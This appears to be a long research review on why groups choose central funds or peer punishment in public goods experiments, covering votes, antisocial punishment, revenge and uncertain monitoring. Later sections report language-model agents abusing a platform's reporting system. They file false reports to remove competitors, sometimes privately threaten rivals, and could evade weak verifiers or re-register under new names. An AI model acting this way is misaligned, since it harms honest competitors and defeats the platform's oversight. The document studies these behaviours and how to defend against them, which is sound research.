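The word "prefer" in the article's title is too strong. If four members of a group pay into the fund and the fifth does not, the fifth saves €0.50 but loses €4 in fines, so paying is the only sensible choice, whatever that player thinks of the fund. If all five pay, each earns €0.55, only €0.15 more than they would get by staying out of the game. Traulsen and colleagues write that the players trapped each other, and that the groups would have gained by replacing the fund with peer punishment. They made the fund this expensive on purpose, because with a cheap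 fund they could not have tested whether players end up with the stable arrangement or the efficient one.

Second-order punishment was also cheaper through the fund. A peer punisher paid separately for each non-punisher they fined, while one payment into the fund covered everybody. This difference may explain part of the fund's success.

### Moving between games

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 238 first-year students from universities in Vienna played for 50 rounds in 18 groups of 12 to 14. Before each round, every player chose to join a game without punishment, a game with peer punishment or a game with a fund, or to stay out. Members of a group who chose the same game played it together.

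The experiment used the variant of the game in which each contribution goes only to the other players. A contributor paid 1 unit, which the experimenters tripled. A peer fine cost the punisher 0.5 and the free rider 1. A payment into the fund also cost 0.5 and raised the fund's fine by 1. If everyone cooperated, each player gained 2 units under peer punishment and 1.5 with the fund. A player who stayed out earned 0.5.

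In nine of the groups, the fund was lenient and fined only free riders. In the other nine, it was strict and also fined contributors who had not paid into it.

| | Groups with a lenient fund | Groups with a strict fund |
|---|---|---|
| Players choosing the fund, first and last round | 31%, then 19% | 36%, then 63% |
| Players choosing peer punishment, first and last round | 56%, then 48% | 55%, then 33% |
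| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Decisions to contribute, all rounds | 48.9% | 88.2% |

Players began with much the same expectations in both sets of groups, then learned different things. With a strict fund, most of the shift took place in the first 20 rounds. With a lenient fund, players started with peer punishment and slowly gave up on it, and six of the nine groups never settled on anything. Hardly anyone supported the lenient fund. Only 54 of the 1,149 decisions in that game were to pay for punishment, compared with 3,155 of 3,174 in the strict fund's game.

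The contribution rates of 88.2 and 48.9 percent cover everyone in each set of groups, including players who chose peer punishment or stayed out, so it is better to compare the fund with peer punishment within the groups that had a strict fund. In those groups, players under peer punishment free rode in 16 percent of decisions, while almost everyone in the fund's game contributed. Yet average earnings, including the 3 units each player received at the start of a round, were practically the same, at 4.49 units under peer punishment and 4.46 with the fund. Free riding and fines reduced earnings under peer punishment about as much as the fee did with the fund.

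Under peer punishment, a few people bore the cost of punishing. In the groups with a strict fund, only 9 percent of decisions in the peer punishment game were to punish. Those who punished earned 3.78 units on average, while contributors who left punishment to others earned 4.77. In the evolutionary model, peer punishers do well because they soon have nobody left to fine. In the experiment, free riders kept appearing, so punishers had to keep paying to fine them.

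The players mostly behaved as the model assumes. About 71 percent of switches were to a strategy that was earning more at the time. But the experimenters encouraged this by showing everyone each strategy's payoffs and allowing 15 seconds for a decision. They also let only contributors punish, ruled out revenge and gave players a fund that could not be corrupted, so they tested both kinds of punishment under favorable conditions.

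### Whom a poor fund should fine first

A strict fund needs enough money to fine both free riders and non-payers. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* reports two experiments, with 172 and 116 students, on what happens when the fund has too little. In the first, the experimenters varied whom the fund fined first.

Although the fund exists to deal with free riders, it worked when it fined non-payers first. Most players then paid, so the fund had few non-payers to fine and could spend the rest of its money on free riders. When it fined free riders first, players stopped supporting it and it ran short.

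As in the evolutionary models, fines on non-payers make paying the better choice once enough others pay. In the second experiment, the players' payments bought much more punishment, and the order of fines no longer mattered.

### Why voters and movers choose differently

Punishing non-punishers (second-order punishment) keeps a fund going, but people rarely do it themselves. *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) examines whether they would set up an authority that does. In the experiment, 125 first-year biology students in Kiel played 35 rounds in groups of five. The game was the same as in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, except for two changes that made the authority cheaper and more effective.

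The first change was that a single taxpayer could establish the authority, and taxpayers split most of its cost. With i taxpayers, each paid €0.05 + €0.50/i for a strict authority, or €0.05 + €0.45/i for a lenient one that ignored tax evasion. If all five paid for the strict authority, each paid €0.15. The second change was that players learned whether an authority existed before they decided whether to contribute.

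Under a lenient authority, each player wants someone else to pay the tax. Suppose each player pays with probability q. If none of the other four pays, a player who also refuses loses the €1.05 that cooperation would have brought, so the expected loss from refusing is 1.05 × (1 − q)⁴. Players are indifferent between paying and refusing when this equals the expected tax, which happens at q = 25.6 percent. At that rate, nobody pays in about 23 percent of rounds, and cooperation fails. Predicted earnings average €0.73, compared with €0.90 under a strict authority that everyone pays for.

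The students came fairly close to these predictions. In the second block of ten rounds, when they played under each authority in turn, 61.4 percent contributed under the lenient one and 96.5 percent under the strict one. Average earnings were €0.63 under the lenient authority and €0.86 under the strict one. Second-order punishment raised earnings here, but it lowered them by about a third with the expensive fund.

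For the last 15 rounds, the students could choose an authority. In ten groups, each player picked one before every round and played only with those who had picked the same one. In the other 15 groups, the players voted once, and the majority's choice applied to everyone for all 15 rounds.

All ten groups of movers had earned more under the strict authority, but only two groups had at least half their members choose it at first. Of the 15 groups that voted, 12 chose it. Over the whole block, movers played under a strict authority 35.6 percent of the time and voters 80 percent. On average, movers earned €0.64 per round and voters earned €0.86.

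In questionnaires afterwards, the movers said they had hoped that everyone would eventually play fair without an authority to punish them. None of their groups cooperated in all 15 rounds without paying taxes. Hilbe and colleagues offer two explanations for why the voters chose differently. The first is that a decision that lasts 15 rounds makes people think further ahead. The second is that a majority vote also binds the others, so voters can consider what is good for the group and not only what suits them. In the Max Planck Society's *Democracy pays*, Hilbe favours the second explanation, saying that people accept rules "only if they know that these rules apply to everyone".

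The experiment can't separate the effect of binding everyone from the effect of making the decision last, because the group voted only once and the result bound everyone. If the group voted again before every round, each decision would still bind everyone but would last only one round. Comparing those results with the existing ones would show which effect matters more.

Moving alone was also risky, because a player who was the only one to choose the strict authority could not play and received €0.40. But two players there could each have earned €0.75 by paying the tax and contributing, more than the movers' actual average. The strict authority therefore needed only two members to be worthwhile, but they had to move at the same time, a coordination problem that a vote removes.

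The movers chose the strict authority more often as the experiment went on, 19.6 percent of the time in the first five rounds and 54.8 percent in the last five. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the Vienna experiment, where players also chose by moving and most ended up with a strict fund. That experiment lasted 50 rounds, and its players never had a choice between a lenient fund and a strict one. Movers may take longer to reach the rule that voters adopt immediately.

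Sellers who can choose between two classifieds boards are in the same position as the movers. A board with strict rules may lose sellers to a lenient competitor for a while, even if all the sellers would earn more under strict rules.

### What a fixed charge does to the vote

Two further experiments let groups vote between peer punishment and a central rule that fined people automatically. Every member paid the same fixed charge for the rule, which ruled out second-order free riding. The experiments therefore mainly tested how much people would pay for it.

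Markussen and colleagues ran their experiment in Copenhagen with 260 voters and 75 people who could not vote. Groups of five played 28 rounds. Each player received 20 points per round, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each member, so full cooperation doubled everyone's earnings from 20 points to 40. The central rule cost each member 2 points per round in some groups and 8 in others.

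The fine also varied, at either 0.4 or 0.8 points for each point kept. Keeping a point instead of contributing it gains a player 0.6 points, so only the larger fine makes contributing worthwhile. Purely selfish players should vote for the larger fine whichever charge applies, since even after the 8-point charge they would have 32 points instead of 20. They should always reject the smaller fine.

The real voters cared at least as much about the price. When they first voted between a central rule and no punishment, more than 70 percent of groups accepted the effective rule when it cost 2 points, but fewer than 20 percent did when it cost 8. Nearly 60 percent accepted the weaker fine when it was cheap.

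Refusing the expensive rule was more reasonable than the theory suggests, because people still contribute something when there is no punishment. Markussen and colleagues calculate that players without punishment contributed about 11 points each, which gives earnings of 31. With the effective fine, they contributed about 19 points and earned 39, but paying the charge for the rule left them with 31, the same as without punishment.

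Peer punishment became more popular with experience. In their first vote, 14 to 25 percent of groups chose it over no punishment, depending on the version of the experiment, and three votes later 50 to 67 percent did. In the second half of the experiment, peer punishment brought in more than it cost in every version, while the central rule did so only when it was cheap and effective. In the final vote between the two, 57 percent of groups chose the central rule when it was cheap and effective, but about two thirds chose peer punishment when the effective rule was expensive.

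Kamei and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Brown University with 375 undergraduates. Groups of five with the same 20 points voted on which kind of punishment to use, and those that chose a central rule also decided what it would fine and how heavily. When the rule had no fixed charge, it won 75 of 87 group votes, or 86 percent. When the charge was 5 points per player per round, the rule won 27 of 96, or 28 percent.

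Contributions ended up above 90 percent of the maximum under both kinds of punishment. Under the central rule, the charge limited a group's earnings to 35 points per player, even if everyone contributed everything. Groups that used peer punishment averaged 36.6 points in the last phase they used it, up from 31.1 in the first. Their earnings rose because contributions were higher and fines were fewer, since players who expected a fine for free riding mostly didn't free ride.

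Almost 98 percent of group decisions on the central rule were to fine free riding rather than contributions. About 13 percent of individual votes were for fining contributions, but the majority usually outvoted them. This supports Sigmund and colleagues' suggestion that people who agree on rules beforehand rarely allow fines on contributors. Under peer punishment, by contrast, a person who wants to fine contributors can do so without anyone's consent.

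### Does it help that people chose the rule?

A rule may work better because people chose it, or because the people who choose it are more cooperative to begin with. In the Brown experiment, groups that repeatedly voted for peer punishment contributed over 6 points more per player, or 30 percent of what each player had to spend, than groups on which the experimenters imposed it. But the comparison involved only four groups that voted and six that did not, the difference was barely significant, and Kamei and colleagues found signs that more cooperative people had tended to choose peer punishment. Markussen and colleagues found a similar benefit from voting, both for peer punishment and for central fines too small to deter a selfish player.

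*Punishment*, a review of the research, cites several experiments in which punishment promoted cooperation better when people decided on it by consensus. It adds that many laboratory studies do not report how many people independently punished each cheater. Some of the improvement that these studies attribute to a fine may therefore come from several people agreeing on it.

The benefit of a vote may not last beyond the people who took part. *Inherited Institutions* compares rules that a group had voted for with the same rules imposed at random. The first generation of players cooperated more under a rule it had chosen, but the second generation, which inherited the rule and knew how it had come about, cooperated no more under a chosen rule than under an imposed one. In a market where traders come and go, most participants will have inherited the rules rather than voted for them.

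### Hired and elected enforcers

None of the funds described so far had anyone in charge. A computer imposed the fines by a fixed rule, and it never missed an offender or punished the wrong person. These experiments show what happens when a group changes how it pays for punishment, but not what happens when it also lets someone else decide whom to punish. Zhang and colleagues argue that paying in advance is the more important difference from peer punishment. In their view, someone who hires another person to take revenge is still engaging in peer punishment, whereas a county has to pay its sheriff even when nobody commits a crime.

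A hired enforcer can be much cheaper than the funds in these experiments. Traulsen and colleagues mention the "hired gun" mechanism, published by James Andreoni and Laura Gee in 2012, which punishes only the member who falls furthest short. That member can escape the fine by contributing more than someone else. If everyone responds to this incentive, contributions rise even though the enforcer never fines more than one member at a time. Experiments have found that this mechanism can sustain cooperation. The enforcer must be able to identify who contributed least, which is easy in a laboratory but harder where contributions differ in kind.

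In a study in Uganda published in 2011, Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested whether people cooperate more when they elect their enforcer. According to Hilbe and colleagues, people contributed more to public goods under elected authorities than under randomly chosen ones. Both kinds of authority could punish, so the power to punish cannot explain the difference by itself.

Groups can also settle on a single enforcer without hiring or electing one. One punisher is often enough, and the difficulty is deciding who it should be. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* reports an experiment in which some members could punish more cheaply than others. Without discussing it, groups tended to leave the job to the member who could do it most cheaply, which made punishment more efficient. This centralizes punishment without a common fund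 and avoids the waste of several people fining the same offender. On a classifieds board, the platform would usually be the cheapest punisher.

### What decides the outcome

The experiments used different amounts of money, but we can compare them by the share of the gain from full cooperation that each player had to give up to pay for central punishment. In Traulsen's experiment, the fund cost each player €0.50 of the €1.05 gain, or 48 percent.

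| Experiment | Share of the gain that central punishment cost | How players chose | Support for central punishment over peer punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamei and colleagues, no charge | 0% | Group vote | 86% of votes |
| Markussen and colleagues, cheap and effective rule | 10% | Group vote | 57% of groups in the last vote |
| Kamei and colleagues, with charge | 25% | Group vote | 28% of votes |
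| Zhang and colleagues, strict fund | 25% | Moving each round | 63% of players in the last round |
| Markussen and colleagues, expensive and effective rule | 40% | Group vote | About a third of groups in the last vote |
| Traulsen and colleagues, strict fund | 48% | Paying or not, each round | Majority paid in 87.5% of the last ten rounds |

When groups voted, central punishment was popular if it was free, but they mostly rejected it once it cost a quarter of the possible gain. A sensible voter would compare that cost with what groups lose to free riding and fines under peer punishment. At Brown, experienced groups lost about 17 percent of the possible gain under peer punishment, so a central rule that cost 25 percent was a worse deal. In Vienna, groups lost about 26 percent under peer punishment, almost exactly what the central punishment fund cost, and players split between the two.

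The fund in the last row cost by far the most, but players still supported it. They had no vote on whether to keep it, and each of them faced heavy fines for being the only one to stop paying. Second-order punishment can therefore sustain a fund that members would be better off without. A group vote would let them end the fund without facing those fines, because everyone would stop paying at the same time.

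The fund did much better in Vienna than the central rule did at Brown, and price does not explain the difference, because both cost a quarter of the gain. Peer fines were weaker in Vienna, where a punisher took away twice what they spent, compared with four times at Brown. Players in Vienna also chose by moving. Their groups were more than twice as large, which could matter because the cost of an authority can be spread over more people. Under the Kiel experiment's formula, a strict authority costs each of five taxpayers €0.15 but would cost each of fifty only €0.06.

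None of these comparisons varied only the size of the group, so this advantage of central punishment in large groups still rests mostly on arithmetic. Large groups also do not always need more enforcement. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* describes experiments by Isaac, Walker and Williams without punishment, in which groups of 40 and 100 came closer to full cooperation than groups of 4 and 10. Each contributed unit returned 0.3 units to every member, so a contribution in a group of 100 created ten times as much value as in a group of 10. When the return was 0.75, group size made no significant difference.

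## What goes wrong when anyone may punish?

Most experiments in which peer punishment raised contributions protected the punisher. Zhang and colleagues, for example, let only contributors punish and ruled out revenge. Without such protection, some people fine those who contribute, and some strike back at whoever fined them. In a 2026 simulation, AI agents misused sanctions to get competitors removed, reporting them for offences that had not happened.

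### Fines for people who contribute

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on the same public goods game played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token a player contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. A player could pay one token to reduce another member's earnings by three, and nobody learned who had punished them. Punishment counted as antisocial if its target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

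Punishment of free riders differed only slightly between the cities, but antisocial punishment differed widely. Without punishment, students in Boston contributed 9.3 tokens on average and students in Muscat 10.0. With punishment, contributions in Boston rose to 18.0, the highest of the 16 cities, while those in Muscat barely changed, at 9.9. Boston had the least antisocial punishment and Muscat the most. Across all the cities, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions was −0.90. In five cities, punishment made no significant difference to contributions.

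Revenge explains part of this. Players who had been punished in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They didn't know who had fined them, but they had the most reason to suspect high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues also mention players who simply want to finish ahead of the others. Fining anyone helps them do so, because a fine costs the punisher one token and the target three.

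Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law is weak and where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues see the damage it does as another reason why modern societies leave punishment to the state. But their correlation suggests that the countries where peer punishment worked worst are also the least able to leave punishment to the state, because their courts and police work badly too.

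### Revenge

In a working paper, Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, gave players who had been fined one chance to fine the punisher in return, which is called counter-punishment. Where groups changed every round, players answered a quarter of the 136 fines in this way. By the tenth and last round, they contributed 3.1 units out of 20, compared with 1.8 in a game without any punishment. In a control session where nobody could hit back, punishment raised last-round contributions from 2.8 to 9.3. (The paper also reports averages over all rounds of 3.77 with counter-punishment and 3.59 without punishment. Its session figures imply about 5.0 instead of 3.77, so the last round is the safer comparison.)

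*Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) reports that cooperators became less willing to punish free riders once they could be punished in return. Groups in which members could retaliate ended up with less money than groups with no punishment.

Players can use a second round of fines for revenge or for second-order punishment, which means fining those who did not punish free riders. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, separated these two uses by varying what players knew. Their 120 students in Rennes played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four.

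| After the first fines, players could | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Do nothing more | 15.5 |
| Fine again, knowing who had fined the others but not who had fined them | 16.2 |
| Fine again, knowing who had fined everyone | 10.6 |
| Fine again, knowing only who had fined them | 7.2 |
| Fine four more times, knowing who had fined everyone | 9.9 |

Players fined those who had punished less than average, but this raised contributions by only 0.7, which was not statistically significant. When players could take revenge, contributions fell by more than half. So people have some taste for the second-order punishment that evolutionary models rely on, but in this experiment their taste for revenge was stronger.

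With five rounds of fines, average earnings stayed below 20 tokens, which is what each player would have kept if nobody had contributed or punished. Denant-Boemont and colleagues describe one feud that shows how players lost their earnings. Player A contributed 12 tokens and player D nothing. A gave D five penalty points, D answered with one, A gave three more, D answered with two, and A gave a final two. Each point took away a tenth of what the target had earned in the contribution stage, and the price per point rose with the number a player bought at once. By the experiment's formulas, if nobody else fined either of them, A fell from 20.8 tokens to −0.4 and D from 32.8 to −3.

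Some players apparently waited to fine others until the last stage, when nobody could retaliate. Hopfensitz and Reuben (2005) found that anger makes people punish free riders and makes those punished retaliate, while guilt restrains retaliation. A fine may therefore work on people who feel they deserved it but provoke those who think it unjust.

### When nobody is sure who did what

In the experiments described so far, players saw exactly what everyone had contributed. Suppose five sellers on a classifieds board are all honest, but each one's listings look false in one round in ten. At least one seller then looks guilty in 41 percent of rounds. If the others punish any seller that looks guilty, they will fine honest sellers by mistake, and a seller that knows it was honest has grounds for revenge.

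Two experiments suggest that people punish too readily when they are unsure what others did. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni found that players punished often even when their information was unreliable. When there was more than a little error in that information, groups that could punish ended up worse off than groups that could not. In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment* (2012), Ambrus and Greiner found that ordinary fines reduced net earnings when information was unreliable, even in long games. A central enforcer with the same evidence would also make mistakes, but it could demand a higher standard of proof, and it would punish each suspected offence once, rather than leaving several peers to punish it separately.

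### The case for peer punishment in long games

Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton argued in 2008 that most experiments were too short to show the benefits of peer punishment. Groups pay for fines early, while they discipline free riders, and collect the gains later. In their 50-round game, groups with peer punishment contributed more and earned more than groups without it.

*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether this holds when people can retaliate. In the experiment, 120 students in Melbourne played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. Some groups had no punishment, and some had a single round of anonymous fines. In the rest, players saw who had fined whom and could keep fining one another until they chose to stop or ran out of money.

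| | No punishment | One anonymous round of fines | Fines with retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 5.2 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Average earnings, rounds 1–15 | 23.5 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Average earnings, rounds 16–30 | 22.7 | 27.7 | 24.3 |

The results with anonymous fines confirmed the argument of Gächter and colleagues. Fines became rarer, and in the second half these groups earned 5 tokens more per round than groups without punishment. Where players could retaliate, the gain was only 1.7 tokens and not statistically significant. Fines stayed common, mostly because two of the ten groups carried on feuds. With so few groups, the experiment can't rule out that fines bring a modest benefit even when players can retaliate. But it suggests that allowing retaliation is risky, because a few groups will waste a lot of money even if most manage well enough.

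Retaliation did not reduce contributions much in Melbourne, although it had in Rennes. This may be because the Melbourne players kept the same identification number throughout, so everyone could build up a record. Andrighetto and colleagues also used fixed identities and found that counter-punishment did not lower cooperation. Whether players could communicate mattered most. AI agents that can return under new names lack fixed identities.

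### Is peer punishment common outside the laboratory?

Francesco Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?*, argues that people in ordinary life rarely punish their peers at a loss to themselves. Experiments show that people will pay to punish when an experimenter offers them the option, but not that groups outside experiments sustain cooperation this way. In the small societies that anthropologists have studied, Guala finds that people mostly rely on responses that burden the punisher less, such as ridicule, gossip and avoiding the offender. Where punishment is heavier, institutions usually coordinate it and reduce the burden on individuals.

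One reply is that people seldom need to carry out a threat that works. In the evolutionary models, peer punishers spend nothing on punishment once everyone contributes, so an observer would see very little punishment in the groups where it matters most. This objection to counting punishments is fair, and it means that rarity alone cannot settle the question. Better evidence would show what people do after someone breaks a rule.

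Field evidence on peer punishment is mixed. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 that the Turkana, East African herders with no central authority to command them in war, punish men who desert or show cowardice on cattle raids. The community discusses serious punishment before anyone carries it out, so the practice is closer to Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model of coordinated punishment than to one person taking on an offender alone. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite a field experiment on encounters between strangers, by Loukas Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, in which fear of counter-punishment kept people from confronting someone who had broken a norm.

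Guala's objection loses some force in an online market, where a report or a bad review costs almost nothing.

### AI agents that report their competitors

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, examined what language-model agents do with a sanction that is free to use. Agents could report one another to the platform for breaking its rules, and an agent that the platform removed earned nothing for the rest of the game. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, in one of three settings:

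- **Social media marketing.** Between 16 and 64 agents each advertise a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. An agent's reward is its number of votes. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
- **Chatbot competition.** Pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies and cover matters such as harmful content and accuracy.
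- **Fishing.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake of 3,000 fish, which recovers slowly and collapses if they catch too many. The rules, adapted from a United Nations code of conduct, require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

Half the agents in each simulation were misaligned, meaning that they tended to act against the rules or the interests of others. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by finetuning a model, which means training it further after it is finished, on bad advice and insecure computer code unrelated to markets or reporting. They gave the others one of three instructions: to win at all costs, to win, with a hint that removing rivals would help, or to use reports explicitly as a weapon. In the simulations with finetuned agents, the good agents had the same base model but were finetuned on good advice and secure code.

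At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. In the social media and chatbot settings, the finetuned misaligned agents filed many false reports, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told these agents to misuse reports. Some gave their reasons in the text they wrote before acting. One wrote that it was reporting another agent because their products competed directly, and that "it's always good to eliminate competition".

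In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to incentives. In a contest for users, removing any rival, honest or not, frees votes for the others. In the lake, agents that overfish do the most harm to everyone else, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the real offenders. A classifieds board resembles the first two settings, because a seller gains from the removal of any rival with similar goods.

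Agents in the fishing setting behaved differently when told to win at all costs and ignore all ethical constraints. They filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds. Because of those instructions, this result is better evidence about operators with bad intentions than about accidental misalignment.

The finding on finetuned agents held when Ye and Steinhardt replaced the main Qwen3 model with GPT-OSS-120B. Doubling the bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples increased false reports, but adding competitors made no clear difference. Misaligned agents occasionally did more than file reports, such as threatening a rival in a private message or asking others to report that rival.

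Two features of the design may exaggerate the abuse. First, a report counted as false if an AI judge had not flagged its target, and this judge missed offenders. A stronger judge found that 28 percent of the chatbot agents cleared by the first judge had broken a rule, as had 13 percent in the social media setting, so some "false" reports may have been true. Second, the chatbot instructions told every agent, in the same sentence, to think about its standing on the leaderboard and about whether to report its last opponent. That could have suggested a link between standing and reporting, but good agents read the same sentence and filed a much smaller share of false reports.

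Agents here misused reports to gain an advantage, which differs from the motive in the human experiments. They had little opportunity for revenge because they never learned who had reported them, though agents in a separate simulated town did attack others that had reported crimes. Hiding the accuser's identity, which worked well in Melbourne, does nothing to stop agents from misusing reports for advantage.

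### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms, starting with the one that had failed:

- **Naive** removes any agent that another agent reports.
- **Checked** has a small language model, the verifier, compare the reported agent's recent actions with the rules. The platform removes the agent only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire** works like Checked, but also removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
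- **RepVote** gives every agent a reliability score based on its past reports. A report adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the target, and the verifier steps in only when that total reaches 0.67.
- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but gives each further false report a larger weight in the reporter's score than the last one.

Under Checked, an agent whose report fails can file another in the next round without penalty. Backfire removes the temptation to do so, but it treats an honest mistake as harshly as a lie. The last two mechanisms address both problems by using an agent's whole record.

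In RepVote, an agent with v valid and f false reports has the score

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts at 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. EscRepVote replaces f, the number of false reports, with k(1 + 2 + … + f). In the main experiments k is 3, so the first false report counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine.

Under RepVote, an agent that has filed one valid report and two false ones has a score of (2 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 2) = 3/6 = 0.50. Under EscRepVote, the two false reports count as 3 + 6 = 9, and the score is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 9) = 3/13 = 0.23. Two reports from agents scoring 0.50 are enough to trigger a check, but it takes three from agents scoring 0.23.

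The difference grows if an agent tries to hide false reports among true ones. To keep its score at 0.67 or above under RepVote, it needs two valid reports for every false one, so it could make 100 of 300 reports false. Under EscRepVote, it needs 6 valid reports to offset one false report, 18 to offset two and 36 to offset three, so it could make only nine of 300 reports false.

The same arithmetic also lowers honest agents' scores in the long run. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under EscRepVote, the score of any agent that keeps making a fixed share of false reports falls towards zero, however small that share is. The formula counts mistakes the same way as lies, so an agent that is right 95 percent of the time would have a score of only 0.20 after 1,000 reports. This hardly matters in a game of 15 rounds, but a permanent marketplace would probably have to stop counting old mistakes after a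 while.

### How the mechanisms scored

A good mechanism removes many offenders and few innocent agents. Ye and Steinhardt measure both aims with one score. They plot the share of offenders removed against the share of innocent agents removed as the game goes on, then divide the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher is better. The table gives averages over eight runs, with the best score in each row in bold.

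| Setting and type of misaligned agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Social media, told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
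| Chatbot, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing, given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
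| Fishing, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

No mechanism came first in every row of the table. Backfire came first most often, in five of the twelve rows, all with agents that had a hint or an order to misuse reports. These agents filed so many false reports that the platform soon removed them. But against the finetuned chatbot agents, Backfire scored 0.72, worse than random removal and the lowest score in the table. Good agents sometimes filed mistaken reports too, and the platform removed them for it.

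EscRepVote ranked first in only four of the twelve rows, but it ranked first or second in eleven and never scored below 1.77. A platform that doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect would therefore do best with EscRepVote. In eight rows, it also used less computing for the verifier than Checked did, because reports from discredited agents often went unchecked.

Small differences in the table mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote with the same settings but only four runs, its score against finetuned social media agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76. The gap between 3.38 and 3.25 in the second row could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Naive and EscRepVote appears in every row.

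### Peers detect, the platform judges

Only Naive lets peers decide who gets punished, and it was at or near the bottom in most rows. The other four mechanisms are hybrids in which peers detect offences and a central verifier judges them. The platform runs and pays for this verifier. The reliability scores also come from the verifier's decisions, so an agent's reputation in RepVote reflects how often the verifier agreed with it, not what its peers think of it.

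The experiment therefore shows that central checking improves peer reporting, but it doesn't show how much the peers contribute. To measure that, Ye and Steinhardt would have had to test a mechanism in which the verifier inspects agents at random instead of waiting for reports. They also didn't test a mechanism that has no verifier and relies on agreement between several reporters. On a large board, reports probably save the platform a lot of work, since it doesn't have to inspect every listing.

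A hybrid also has the weaknesses of its verifier. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, so that checks would take little compute. They note that a sophisticated agent could try to deceive the verifier directly, but none of their agents was set up to do this. Their agents also could not leave and come back. On an open registry, an operator whose agent has a score of 0.23 could register it again under a new identity and start at 0.67. The agent could then file a false report and trigger another check, but the report would remove an honest competitor only if the verifier also made a mistake.

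## Do AI agents punish free riders, and does punishment change what they do?

AI agents sometimes punish free riders. But when language models could both punish and reward, they mostly rewarded, and adding punishment to a public goods game did not reliably raise their contributions. So far, threatening agents with sanctions has worked better than imposing them. Several models changed a purchasing decision when their instructions mentioned a likely fine. In a simulated town, an agent instructed to stir up conflict usually offended again within one turn of being sanctioned.

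### Joining a group that can punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiment in which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose between a game with sanctions and one without. Seven agents running on the same language model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and divided it among its members. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the other agent one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. Each agent earned 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

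The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so they could not carry on feuds or build reputations. The experimenters gave them no hint about whether to cooperate.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 | Almost none by the end | – |
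| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
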